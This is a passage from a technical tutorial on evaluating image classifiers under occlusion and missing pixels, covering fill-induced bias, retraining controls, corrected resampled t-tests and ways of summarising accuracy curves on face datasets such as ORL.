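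The researchers blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. Each token includes its patch's position, and self-attention works on a set of tokens of any size, so some tokens can be deleted without changing the positions of the others or filling in replacement values. Both networks had been trained with only basic cropping and flipping, so neither had learned to handle black squares.

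Removing half of the patches at random shifted ResNet-50's predictions from a nearly even spread over the 1,000 categories towards a few unrelated ones, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in scattered black squares looks a bit like a crossword, which makes the crossword predictions understandable. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. ViT-S's predictions stayed evenly spread, and when one changed, the new category tended to be related to the old one.

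Filling the missing pixels with the mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave similar results to black on ResNet-50. Blur reduced the bias without removing it, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred photograph, so blur also removed less information than the other fills.

The comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-S changes both the network and the method of removing patches, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches blacked out. It still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and deleting the tokens instead reduced the bias further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

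Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, a counterpart to token deletion for convolutional networks. The method carries the mask through the network and, before each layer, extends the visible region with averages of neighbouring values so that the filters don't respond to an artificial edge. Without retraining, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with up to half of an image's patches removed, compared with 0.1% with black patches in Naseer and colleagues' test.

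Layer masking also corrected an odd result. With black patches, ResNet-50's average accuracy over the curve was higher when the most salient patches were removed first (34%) than when patches were removed at random (18%). Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that salient patches usually adjoin one another, so removing them doesn't create a crossword pattern. With layer masking, the averages were 48% for salient patches first and 58% for random removal, as one would expect if lost information were the main cause of the errors.

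Token deletion can only remove whole patches, so when the damage doesn't line up with the tokens, Jain and colleagues delete every token that contains a missing pixel. A 112 × 112 block covers 25% of a 224 × 224 image, but if its edges fall inside tokens, it touches 64 of the 196 tokens, or 33%. The technique is useless for scattered missing pixels, because with just 1% of pixels missing at random, 92% of tokens contain at least one.

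Results on medical images are less favourable to the technique. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a vision transformer on brain scans, where black patches pushed its predictions towards "healthy". Their measure compares the share of images assigned to each class c after damage, q(c), with the share before damage, p(c):

bias = Σ q(c) log(q(c) / p(c))

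The score is zero if the class shares don't change. For two equally common classes, a shift to 80% and 20% gives 0.19. On one of the study's three sets of medical images, the transformer scored 0.170 with black patches and 0.097 with the mean colour. Blocking attention to the missing patches, which should have the same effect as deleting their tokens, only reduced the score to 0.150.

Some of the shift on the brain scans may be reasonable. If the missing patches contain the tumour, "healthy" is a sensible prediction however the network handles missing patches. But Sridhar and colleagues report that the shift persisted when they kept the central patches most likely to contain a tumour, so hidden tumours probably don't explain all of it.

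### Separating lost information from an unfamiliar fill

The simplest control is to repeat the test with several fills. Black, grey and noise hide exactly the same pixels, so any consistent gap between their curves must come from the fills. Curves that agree are harder to interpret, since Jain and colleagues found several fills about equally harmful. It is better to use different kinds of fill, such as a flat colour and a blur, and to add token deletion or a masked fit if the method allows it. It also helps to run the classifier on an image made only of fill. If it confidently assigns a plain black image to one person, larger black blocks will probably bias its predictions for other images towards that person too.

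Counting how often each class is predicted can help separate the effect of lost information from that of the fill, and it requires no new runs. Wrong answers should mostly go to classes that resemble the right one if lost information is the main problem, but they tend to collect in a few classes, whatever the image shows, if the fill is. In a test with 455 images of 38 people, each person appears about 12 times on average, so 100 predictions of the same person would be a strong warning that the fill is affecting the results. Balasubramanian and Feizi summarise the spread of predicted classes by its entropy. Assuming natural logarithms, ResNet-50's average entropy over the curve corresponds to about 13 equally common classes with black patches and about 280 with layer masking.

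A control that takes more computation is to retrain the network on damaged images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach, called remove-and-retrain, to judge methods that rank pixels by importance. It trains five new networks for each ranking method and damage level, using images without the top-ranked pixels. Because their training images contain the fill, a drop in these networks' accuracy is better evidence that the missing pixels contained useful information.

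Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half of the patches removed from the training images. Each network took about 20 hours to train on four graphics processors. ResNet-50 then kept its original predictions through much more damage than before, while ViT-S behaved much as it had without retraining. In Sridhar and colleagues' study, retraining on damaged images brought the bias score below 0.03 on all three sets of medical images.

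Retraining the network on damaged images, however, changes what the accuracy curve measures. The original curve shows how well a network trained on clean images recognises damaged ones. After retraining, the curve shows how well a network of the same design can recognise images from the visible pixels when it has been trained on that kind of damage. The new network may use features that the original did not. If several parts of an image carry the same information, the new network's accuracy may not fall until all of them are missing, even if the original network relied on only one.

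Comparing the two curves still helps show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from missing information. Suppose a network scores 76% on clean images and 10% with half of each image missing, and a retrained copy scores 60% on the same damaged images. The visible pixels therefore held enough information to recover at least 50 of the 66 percentage points lost. The remaining 16 are an upper estimate of the loss caused by missing information, because a better network might recover some of them too. The 10% score is still the relevant one for predicting how the original network would perform in use.

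The damage level during training also matters. A network trained with half of each image missing may not handle 10% or 90% damage as well, so plotting a full curve across damage levels ideally requires retraining the network at several of them.

Training on damaged images can also introduce bias if the damage differs between classes. *Mitigating representation bias caused by missing pixels in methane plume detection* (Wąsala, Maasakkers and colleagues, 2025) studied satellite images in which clouds and other obstacles leave gaps. The model learned to associate the share of valid pixels with the presence of a plume, so it missed plumes in images with many gaps. Filling the gaps or resampling the training images reduced this bias without lowering precision or recall. In a damage test, drawing the training masks independently of the class prevents the problem.

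Retraining only the classifier is often enough, and it shows whether the frozen representation still contains the identity. Sridhar and colleagues went further and left the whole network unchanged, fitting only a linear correction to its class scores. On the image set where black patches had produced a bias of 0.170, the correction reduced it to 0.009. It also improved accuracy on the brain scans, so the scores must have retained useful evidence that the uncorrected predictions missed.

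## Repeated random splits and fair comparison of methods

With any method, not just neural networks, the experimenter has to choose whether to damage only the test images, only the training images, or both.

### Which images to damage

Damaging only the test images measures how well a method trained on clean images works on damaged ones. Wright and colleagues tested SRC this way. The design suits a system that stores good photographs of each person and later has to recognise those people when they are wearing scarves and sunglasses.

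Damaging only the training images tests whether learning is robust to bad data. If accuracy on clean test images drops, the damage has affected the basis images, the network's weights or the classifier. This design suits matrix factorisation, which learns its basis images from the training set.

Yin and colleagues damage both the training and test images. They point out that SRC is robust to damaged test images provided the training images are clean. If a training image is corrupted, every mixture that SRC builds from it contains some of that corruption. But damaging the training images also makes them more like the damaged test images. These two effects oppose each other, and a curve from this design shows only the net result.

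Running all four combinations of clean and damaged training and test images separates the effects of damage in each set. Suppose a method scores 95% when all images are clean, 60% when only the test images are damaged, 90% when only the training images are, and 80% when both are. Damaging the training images lowered accuracy by 5 points on clean test images but raised it by 20 on damaged ones, so the method learned something about handling the damage, which the 80% score alone would not show.

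### Split, tune, damage, train, test

One repeat of a comparison runs in this order, and the experimenter then starts again with a new split:

```
for r = 1 to J:
    split the images at random into a training part and a test part
    hold back some of the training part as validation images
    for each method:
        choose its settings on the validation images
    for each damage level p:
        damage the test images, the training images or both,
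            with masks saved for repeat r
        for each method:
            train on the whole training part with the chosen settings
            record its accuracy on the test images
```

If only the test images are damaged, each method needs training just once per split.

Experimenters must split the photographs into training and test sets before damaging them. If an experimenter makes five damaged copies of every photograph and then randomly divides the copies into halves, about 94% of the test images will have at least one other copy of the same photograph in the training set. At p = 0.3 with scattered pixels, about 49% of the pixels are intact in both of any two copies, so a method can score well by matching the photograph instead of recognising the person.

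Small image sets leave few images for validation. A half-split of ORL gives five training photographs per person, and holding back one per person leaves 40 validation images. At 80% accuracy, a score on 40 images has a standard error of 6 points, which is too large to choose between similar settings. Validating on each of the five photographs in turn gives 200 predictions without using the test images.

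Tuning on the damaged test images leaks information, because the chosen settings then partly fit chance features of those images and masks. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 2 points. The best of the ten will look about 3 points better than it is, on average. Real settings are scored on the same test images, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but a competitor run once with its default settings gets none.

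Tuning separately at each damage level causes a subtler leak. The method of Yin and colleagues has a weight that sets the penalty for attributing part of an image to error, and a heavily damaged image presumably calls for a smaller penalty. Choosing that weight separately for each p effectively gives the method information about the amount of damage, even if the choice uses only validation images. A deployed system would need a single setting that covers all levels. Yin and colleagues describe no validation set, so a reader can't tell how much their settings depend on the test images.

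Researchers who study deep networks may also be tempted to choose settings using test data. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a training technique that keeps the early filters whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted and adds flipped or rearranged copies of them. Their tables for choosing the technique's default settings list accuracy on ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark that also supplies much of their main evidence. The influence of test data looks mild, since they did not simply pick the highest scores. For one setting, they chose an option with 34.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C over one with 36.8%, and the chosen option did better on clean images. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the settings on held-out training photographs.

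Methods also need equal opportunities for tuning. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) compared four frozen video encoders by training a probe of the same design for each, with no adjustment for individual encoders. This prevents a larger or better-tuned probe from deciding the ranking, though one design can still suit some encoders better than others. On their second dataset, the probes for two of the leading encoders, V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, were still improving when training reached its limit, so the shared schedule held these encoders back and can't explain their lead.

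### Four sources of variation

If someone repeats a damage test from scratch, the accuracy will change for four reasons:

- The split puts different photographs in the training and test parts.
- The mask hides different pixels.
- The initialisation changes the solution that a factorisation or network reaches from the same data.
- The test set is finite, so another sample of images would contain a different number of hard ones.

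The last of these is the easiest to calculate. For accuracy a on n independent test images, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 70% accuracy on 200 ORL images, that is 3.2 percentage points.

Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, separate uncertainty due to the test sample from uncertainty due to the training data. Which is larger often depends on the method, but for stable methods such as linear regression, it is usually the test sample's. They add that the choice of splits should matter less as the number of splits grows, and that the formal theory for any of the interval methods they discuss does not cover randomness inside the training algorithm.

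Published tests often repeat only some of these steps. Factorisation studies may keep the images fixed and restart the algorithm from, say, ten random initialisations. Tests that remove patches from a trained network's input images may redraw only the mask, perhaps five times. Yin and colleagues repeat every experiment ten times, but what changes between repeats depends on the experiment. On ORL, they randomly split each person's photographs into halves and randomly place the blocks. In their pixel-corruption test on AR, the recording session determines which photographs are used for training and which for testing, so the ten repeats can vary only the noise and any randomness in the algorithms.

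A standard deviation over one source of variation does not measure the others. Suppose accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 2 points between splits, 1 point between initialisations and 0.5 points between masks. An experimenter who trains one model and tests it with ten masks will find a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a standard error of 0.16 points. But someone who repeats the experiment with a new split and initialisation should expect the result to vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If each repeat involves retraining anyway, redrawing the split, initialisation and mask together every time captures all three sources without extra computation. Error bars should always come with a statement of what the experimenter redrew.

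### Why repeated splits are not independent

Repeated splits reuse the same images. In two random half-splits of ORL, the test parts share about half of their photographs, and so do the training parts. A photograph that one method always misclassifies will add to its error count in about five of ten splits. Ten splits therefore provide much less information than ten separate collections of faces.

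Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out the consequences. Let d₁, …, d_J be the differences in accuracy between two methods on J splits. If each has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, their mean d̄ has variance

Var(d̄) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

More splits shrink only the second term. The sample variance s² of the J differences has an expected value of σ²(1 − ρ), because shifts shared by all the splits don't add to the spread between them. An ordinary paired t-test estimates the variance of the mean as s²/J, which is too small. The correct multiplier for s² is 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ).

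The difficulty is that ρ is unknown, and the results from the splits can't provide an unbiased estimate of the variance. Nadeau and Bengio get round this with a simplification. They pretend that a method's error on an image depends only on that image, and not on which images were in the training part. The correlation between two splits then equals the share of images in each test part, n_test/(n_train + n_test), and ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes n_test/n_train. The corrected resampled t-test is

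t = d̄ / √((1/J + n_test/n_train) s²)

with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

In an invented example with ten half-splits, one method beats another by an average of 1.9 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.0. The 1.9 points match the average lead that Yin and colleagues report over one competitor on ORL, but the standard deviation is made up because they don't report any.

| | Ordinary paired t-test | Corrected test |
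|---|---|---|
| Variance factor | 1/10 = 0.1 | 1/10 + 1 = 1.1 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.63 | 2.10 |
| t | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.015 | 0.39 |
| 95% interval for the lead (points) | 0.5 to 3.3 | −2.8 to 6.6 |

The lead would be significant under the ordinary test, but the corrected test gives no good evidence of one. If the experimenter ran 100 splits and got the same mean and standard deviation, the ordinary t would rise to 9.5 even though the experimenter had collected no new photographs, while the corrected t would stay at 0.9.

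Half-splits are an extreme case because n_test/n_train is 1. With nine training images for every test image, the ratio falls to 1/9, but the correction can still change the conclusion. In a worked example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), 50 such splits give a mean difference of 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055, while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.091. Moving from half-splits to nine-to-one splits reduces the correction, but it also makes each difference noisier because the test sets are smaller.

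In a shorter version of their paper, Nadeau and Bengio checked the test by simulation. They drew 500 sets of 300 examples from a collection of 20,000 letter images and compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The tests should have rejected a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it far more often, while the corrected test's rejection rate was close to 10% or slightly above, both when the training and test parts were equal in size and when the training part was five times as large. They also found that using more than 15 splits added little power to detect real differences.

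### Objections and alternatives

Nadeau and Bengio call their approximation "gross" and defend it only as better than assuming no correlation. It works best for methods that change little when the training images change, and they name nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees as methods that change a lot. SRC on ORL may also change a lot, since it has only five photographs to rebuild each person from. The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. Dependence on the training images adds noise that differs between splits, which would make the corrected test too cautious, but the training parts also overlap, which could make it too lenient.

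No formula can remove the difficulty entirely. K-fold cross-validation, which cuts the data into K parts and tests on each part once, has a similar limit. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of its variance is unbiased for every kind of data. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues describe most published intervals for prediction error as heuristic adjustments of naive procedures.

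Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a deliberately conservative test, which divides the data into two halves, runs the whole comparison in each and estimates the variance from the disagreement between them. Repeating this for several divisions multiplies the computing time, and each half of ORL would have only five photographs per person to share between training and testing. For K-fold cross-validation, Bayle and colleagues proved in 2020 that their confidence intervals for the average error of the K fitted models approach the correct coverage as the dataset grows. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 methods on 19 prediction problems, all using tables of data rather than images, and report that those intervals performed very well for that average error. A permutation test shuffles the labels to check whether a method beats chance, so it is of little help in choosing between two methods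 that both do.

These methods assume independent examples, which is a more basic problem for face tests. ORL's 400 photographs show only 40 people, and a recognition method that handles one person's glasses badly may fail on several of that person's pictures. Resampling people instead of photographs would show how much one method's lead over another depends on which people are in the collection.

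Repeated random splits are unnecessary if the question concerns one trained network and a separate test set. The ordinary standard error then describes how that network's accuracy would vary with another sample of test images, but not how a second network of the same design would perform. Finding that out requires training a second network.

### Matching the splits and masks

Using the same splits and damaged images for every method also makes the comparison more precise, because an unlucky draw affects all the methods and much of its effect cancels in the differences between their results.

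Suppose method A identifies 148 of 200 damaged faces and method B identifies 140, a lead of 4 percentage points. If the two methods were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be 4.5 points. If they were tested on the same images, the experimenter can count the faces on which only one method is right. Suppose A alone is right on 14 faces and B alone on 6. The standard error is then 2.2 points, about half as large, because the 180 faces on which the methods agree cancel out of the difference. The 4-point lead is still less than two standard errors, so a single split of this size would not be enough to show that A is better.

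Alrasheed and colleagues used the same 1,720 video clips for every kind and severity of occlusion, so each occluded clip has a clean counterpart. This matching matters when dividing accuracy on damaged clips by accuracy on clean ones. On their second dataset, the encoder VideoPrism scored 41.5% on the full set of clean test clips but 34.1% on the clean versions of the subset used for the damage tests. It kept 66% of its accuracy under corruption when compared with the matched subset, but would have appeared to keep only 54% when compared with the full set. Using the full set would have lowered the figure for V-JEPA 2.1, the strongest encoder, only from 87% to 85%, so it would have exaggerated the gap between the two encoders.

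Even on the same clips, the encoders may not have received identical masks, because each took video at its own resolution and length. The study also used only one random seed for the occlusion tests, so it doesn't show how much the results depend on which clips were sampled or which masks were drawn. The encoders ranked in the same order when the experiments were repeated on a second dataset, which is better evidence that the ranking is not due to chance.

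Alrasheed and colleagues' p-values make their evidence look stronger than it is. They compared how much the features of V-JEPA 2.1 and VideoMAEv2 changed under nine conditions (three kinds of occlusion, each at three severities). They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size and checks whether one sign dominates. V-JEPA 2.1 was more stable in all nine conditions, which gives p = 1/2⁹ ≈ 0.002, the smallest value possible with nine pairs. But the conditions reuse the same clips and the same two networks, so they are not independent trials.

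### Repeating the baseline

Random seeds are harder to match than masks, because the same seed doesn't affect two different training procedures in comparable ways. Training both methods several times addresses this. Yang and colleagues used eight seeds to train ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with their technique, but list only one result for the baseline without it.

| Training run | Clean ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
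|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.2% | 32.9% |
| Seed 1 | 68.5% | 34.2% |
| Seed 2 | 68.4% | 35.1% |
| Seed 3 | 68.2% | 34.9% |
| Seed 4 | 68.5% | 35.3% |
| Seed 5 | 68.3% | 35.4% |
| Seed 6 | 68.2% | 35.0% |
| Seed 7 | 68.2% | 35.8% |
| Seed 8 | 68.5% | 37.6% |

The eight runs differ by at most 0.3 points on clean images but by up to 3.4 points on corrupted ones. Networks with similar accuracy on clean images can therefore differ noticeably on corrupted ones, which repeating only the clean test would not have shown. The ImageNet-C scores have a mean of 35.4% and a standard deviation of 1.0 point. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, so the standard error from using a finite number of them is smaller, at most about 0.2 points.

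All eight runs beat the baseline, by 2.5 points on average. That lead would be about seven standard errors if the baseline's score were exact, but another baseline run could easily have scored differently. If baseline runs vary as much as the other eight, the lead is only about 2.4 standard errors, right at the usual 5% threshold. With eight baseline runs averaging the same score, it would be about five standard errors. The technique probably helps, and Yang and colleagues report gains on many other networks, but the gain on ResNet-18 is uncertain by a point or two.

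The variation between seeds also casts doubt on the paper's finer choices. The six ways of altering filters that Yang and colleagues considered scored between 34.9% and 35.6% on ImageNet-C, a narrower range than changing the seed produced. A ranking based on one run of each could easily change with new seeds.

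## Reading and summarising an accuracy curve

The ranking of two methods can depend on how the experimenter reduces each accuracy curve to a single number, even if every point on both curves is exact. Yin and colleagues' block-occlusion test on ORL shows this. They shrank the faces to 28 × 23 pixels and pasted an unrelated picture over a randomly placed block in every training and test image. They list mean accuracy over ten repeats for ten methods, including SRC, robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) and their own method, RBDS, which learns a dictionary and discourages using one person's building blocks to represent another.

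| Occluded area | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRC | 95.2% | 91.7% | 86.0% | 75.8% | 61.8% | 54.0% |
| Robust PCA | 89.3% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 76.6% | 72.0% | 66.2% |
| RBDS | 96.0% | 94.7% | 91.9% | 89.2% | 80.1% | 73.5% |

RBDS is more accurate than SRC and robust PCA at every level, so it will rank first in most summaries. The other two are harder to rank because their curves cross. SRC leads robust PCA by 5.9 points on clean images and by 3.0 points at 20% occlusion, but trails by 0.8 points at 30% and by 12.2 points at 50%. If accuracy changes linearly between the measured levels, the curves cross at about 28% occlusion, where both methods score 78%.

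### Six summaries of the same curves

In the formulas below, A(p) is accuracy at damage level p, A(0) is clean accuracy and c is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 2.5% for ORL's 40 people.

| Summary | Formula | SRC | Robust PCA | RBDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a fixed level, 50% | A(0.5) | 54.0% | 66.2% | 73.5% |
| Absolute drop at 50% | A(0) − A(0.5) | 41.2 points | 23.1 points | 22.5 points |
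| Retained accuracy at 50% | A(0.5) / A(0) | 56.7% | 74.1% | 76.6% |
| Retained accuracy at 50%, corrected for chance | (A(0.5) − c) / (A(0) − c) | 55.6% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Mean accuracy by area, 0% to 50% | area under the curve / 0.5 | 78.0% | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Level at which accuracy crosses 80% | p where A(p) = 80% | 25.9% | 24.7% | 40.2% |

Robust PCA beats SRC on every summary except the last. At 20% occlusion, the fixed-level accuracy would also favour SRC, by 86.0% to 83.0%. The absolute drop at 20% would still favour robust PCA, which loses 6.3 points while SRC loses 9.2, because SRC starts from a higher accuracy. Someone choosing a system for lightly occluded faces should prefer SRC, since it identifies more of them.

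**Retained accuracy** helps compare methods or datasets with different clean accuracies. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, calls it "relative robustness" and describes it as independent of absolute performance. But the study also found a linear relationship between relative robustness and absolute performance across its models. Dividing by clean accuracy puts the scores on a common scale, but more accurate models may still be more robust.

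The absolute drop has the opposite problem, because a model that loses 20 points keeps 79% of its accuracy if it starts at 95% but only 50% if it starts at 40%. *CHAOS* (2025), which tests models that interpret charts, combines the relative and absolute drops in one score for this reason. Readers can't recover either drop from the combined score, so it doesn't replace listing the two accuracies. Corruption benchmarks often use the mean corruption error, which divides the model's error by a reference network's error.

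**The area under the curve** uses every measured level. The usual calculation joins neighbouring points with straight lines. For SRC, with six equally spaced levels, the mean accuracy is

(95.2/2 + 91.7 + 86.0 + 75.8 + 61.8 + 54.0/2) / 5 = 78.0

If each image, once misclassified, stays misclassified as the damage grows, the curve shows the share of images not yet misclassified at each level of damage. The area then also gives the average damage at which an image is first misclassified, counting images still classified correctly at 50% as 50%. This average is 39.0% occlusion for SRC and 39.7% for robust PCA.

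However, the result depends on the range of levels tested. Between 0% and 20% occlusion, SRC has a mean accuracy of 91.2% and robust PCA has 87.1%, so stopping the test at 20% would reverse their order. The area under the curve also weights all occlusion levels equally, although a real system may receive many slightly occluded faces and few that are half hidden. If the experimenter knows how often each level occurs, an average weighted by those frequencies is better.

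**The threshold level** should be the lowest accuracy acceptable for the intended use, so that the crossing point shows how much damage a system can take before it becomes too inaccurate. This choice can decide which method ranks higher. SRC falls below 80% accuracy at a higher occlusion level than robust PCA, but it falls below 75% at a lower one, 30.6% compared with 33.5%. Robust PCA has no crossing at a threshold of 90%, because its accuracy starts at 89.3%.

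Small errors in accuracy also move the crossing, especially where the curve is flat. Near 80% accuracy, SRC loses about 1.0 point for each extra percentage point of occlusion, while robust PCA loses 0.64. A one-point error in accuracy therefore moves SRC's crossing by 1.0 percentage point and robust PCA's by 1.6, when the two crossings are only 1.2 percentage points apart.

A second set of results suggests that this gap is too small to trust. Xie, Yin and Wu (2019) ran almost the same ORL test in *Low-rank representations with incoherent dictionary for face recognition*, and SRC scored 83.2% at 20% occlusion and 73.0% at 30%. That puts SRC's 80% crossing at 23.1%, below robust PCA's 24.7% in the other paper. They did not test robust PCA, so its crossing might also have been different in their test. SRC's mean accuracy by area was 75.6% and its retained accuracy at 50% was 52%, so robust PCA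 would still have the advantage on those two summaries.

Correcting for chance makes little difference with 40 people but matters a lot with few classes. If a two-class method falls from 90% to 60%, it keeps 67% of its accuracy but only (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 25% of its advantage over guessing. If the classes are unequal in size, the correction should use the accuracy of always naming the most common class.

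### When dividing by clean accuracy misleads

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, divided the whole area by clean accuracy. They tested versions of CLIP, a kind of network that learns from captioned pictures, on 18 types of vehicle. One test scattered small grey dots over the images to imitate snow, covering from 0% to 100% of the pixels in steps of 5%. Without further training, the network chose the vehicle name that best matched each image. They then trained either a classifier on the frozen representation or the whole network. Multiplying their scores by clean accuracy recovers the mean accuracy.

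| Training on vehicles | Clean accuracy | Area divided by clean accuracy | Mean accuracy by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Classifier only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole network | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The fully trained network was at least as accurate as the untrained version at every snow level, yet it got a lower robustness score. Van Woerden and colleagues attribute this to their definition of robustness. The fully trained network is still the better choice for accuracy.

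Training only the classifier produced a trade-off. That version started 28.4 points above the untrained network, but at 30% snow it scored 43.1%, compared with 49.1% for the untrained network. Their mean accuracies are almost equal, so the area under each curve alone would not show that the curves cross.

Chance also inflates this kind of score for weak models. At 100% occlusion, every image is plain grey and a network can get only about one in 18 right, or 5.6%. That would be 10% of the untrained network's clean accuracy but 6% of the fully trained network's. The printed formula also adds up n intervals but divides by n − 1 instead of n, so a method with constant accuracy would score slightly above the intended maximum of 1.

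### Crossing curves

Accuracy curves commonly cross in other robustness tests too. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) ranked four training methods under adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image. The order was different at each of three attack sizes. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, had the lowest error at the smallest size (38%) and the highest at the largest (92%).

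Risse and colleagues also proved that the choice of attack sizes can completely determine which classifier does better. For any two sets of attack sizes with no size in common, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every size in the first set and the other does better at every size in the second. The proof uses constructed data, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Of the 22 recent papers they checked, 12 reported results for only one attack size, so readers can't tell whether the ranking would change at other sizes. Risse and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve.

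Accuracy curves can cross when networks are trained on different amounts of occlusion. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) trained copies of a car-recognition network on images with different maximum amounts of grey occlusion. Each copy tended to do best near its training maximum, and no copy was best at all levels. Their system therefore estimates how much of each image is occluded, greys out the occluder and picks a suitable copy. Its area under the curve was 23.7 points higher than that of a network trained on clean images, but part of this gain comes from greying out the occluder rather than from switching networks.

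When two curves cross, reporting where they cross is more useful than naming an overall winner. In Xie and colleagues' ORL results, an earlier method called RCBD leads from 0% to 30% occlusion, but their own method is ahead at 50%, with 77.7% accuracy compared with 73.1%. RCBD's mean accuracy, calculated from the area under the curve, is slightly higher, at 88.0% compared with 87.6%. Their method is the better choice for heavily occluded faces, but its mean accuracy is not a reason to prefer it across the whole range.

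### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that good and mediocre methods get similar scores. On clean ORL images, nine of the ten methods in Yin and colleagues' table score between 94.5% and 96.7%, a difference of about four of the 200 test images. At 50% occlusion, the same nine range from 42.0% to 73.5%.

The choice of measure can also create a ceiling. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tested how well networks' features match an object to rendered views of it in similar poses. One measure counts a success if any correct view appears among the top few matches. Most networks succeeded when the query was a clean rendering, so this measure separated them poorly. The main measure scores the order of the matches, with a maximum of 1, and gives partial credit for views that are nearly right.

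On that main measure, the score of DeiT III, a family of vision transformers, stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 as more of the object was hidden in photographs, from the most visible objects to those with less than a quarter of their surface showing. Yeasmin and colleagues call this a floor effect rather than robustness, since the score was low throughout. DeiT III had scored 0.88 on clean renderings and 0.52 on photographs overall, so most of the drop came from the move to photographs, which left little room for occlusion to lower the score further.

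A random ranking would score above zero on this measure, because even unrelated views get partial credit. Two random rotations differ by about 126° on average, which gives a score of 0.30, and symmetric objects score higher. Scoring a random ranking on the same objects would show how close DeiT III was to chance.

Comparing methods is pointless once their accuracy has hit its floor. In *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers*, Römer and Dickscheid (2026) tested video networks with nearly the whole frame blacked out. In clips of drifting stripes, they left one 16 × 16 patch visible, or 1.6% of a 128 × 128 frame. They measured the relative drop, which is one minus the fraction of accuracy retained. They left out UCF101, a dataset of human actions, because the occlusion drove every model to low accuracy and the results varied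 too much between runs.

Leaving UCF101 out of the ranking was sensible, because accuracies near zero give every model a relative drop close to 100%. But listing those accuracies would have shown readers how severe the test was. Testing UCF101 with more of the frame visible could also have revealed differences between models that the occlusion hid.

### Typical shapes

Some accuracy curves stay flat and then fall sharply, as SRC's does in Wright and colleagues' pixel-corruption test, where the steepest drop is between 70% and 80% corruption. The threshold level summarises such a curve well because accuracy crosses almost any threshold on the same steep stretch. Extra measurements between 60% and 80% would help locate the breakdown point more than extra ones on the flat part.

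The accuracy of Robust PCA on ORL falls steadily, by 1.3 to 6.4 points for each extra 10% of occlusion. A curve like this has no natural breakdown point, so the area under it or its average slope describes it better.

Accuracy can collapse early. For example, the CLIP network with only its classifier trained lost almost half of its accuracy by 30% snow. Steps of 10% or more can miss the start of such a fall, so it helps to add levels such as 2% and 5%.

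The curve's shape also depends on how much evidence goes into each decision. *Robust Bayesian Method for Simultaneous Block Sparse Signal Recovery* (2016) reports SRC's accuracy on Extended Yale B at five increasing occlusion rates. With one test image per decision, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.6%, 71.3%, 54.2% and 36.0%. With five images used jointly, it stayed at 100% at the first two rates, then fell to 97.8%, 92.5% and 68.0%.

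A smooth average curve can also hide sudden failures. If each person in a dataset abruptly becomes unrecognisable at a different damage level, the average curve slopes gently. Plotting a few people or classes separately would show the abrupt drops.

### What to report

A table of accuracy at every level, including 0%, is the most useful thing to publish. Yin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues give their ORL results this way, but they only plot their pixel-corruption results on AR, so readers have to estimate those values from the graph. The table also needs the number of test images, the number of classes and the accuracy of guessing.

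Reporting results from each repeat is better than reporting only the means. Readers can compute the average drop or area from the means, but not the average retained accuracy or threshold level, because the average of ten ratios generally differs from the ratio of two averages. Listing which test images each method got right at each level would also let readers compare methods image by image, as significance tests often require.

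*Beyond Landmark Extraction* (2026) is a good example of paired comparison. It uses the same three random block placements for every representation at each severity, and reports the differences between representations as well as the drop from clean accuracy. It also averages within each participant first, so people with many photographs don't dominate the result. But its occlusion percentages refer to the width and height of the image, so a "30%" block covers only 9% of the area. Readers need to know this before plotting the curve on the same axis as the ORL results.

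## Sparse coding and least squares on damaged test images

Sparse coding and least squares both rebuild a test image as a weighted sum of training images. They differ in how they treat the parts of the image that the sum can't reproduce, which largely explains their accuracy curves on damaged faces.

### How SRC identifies a face

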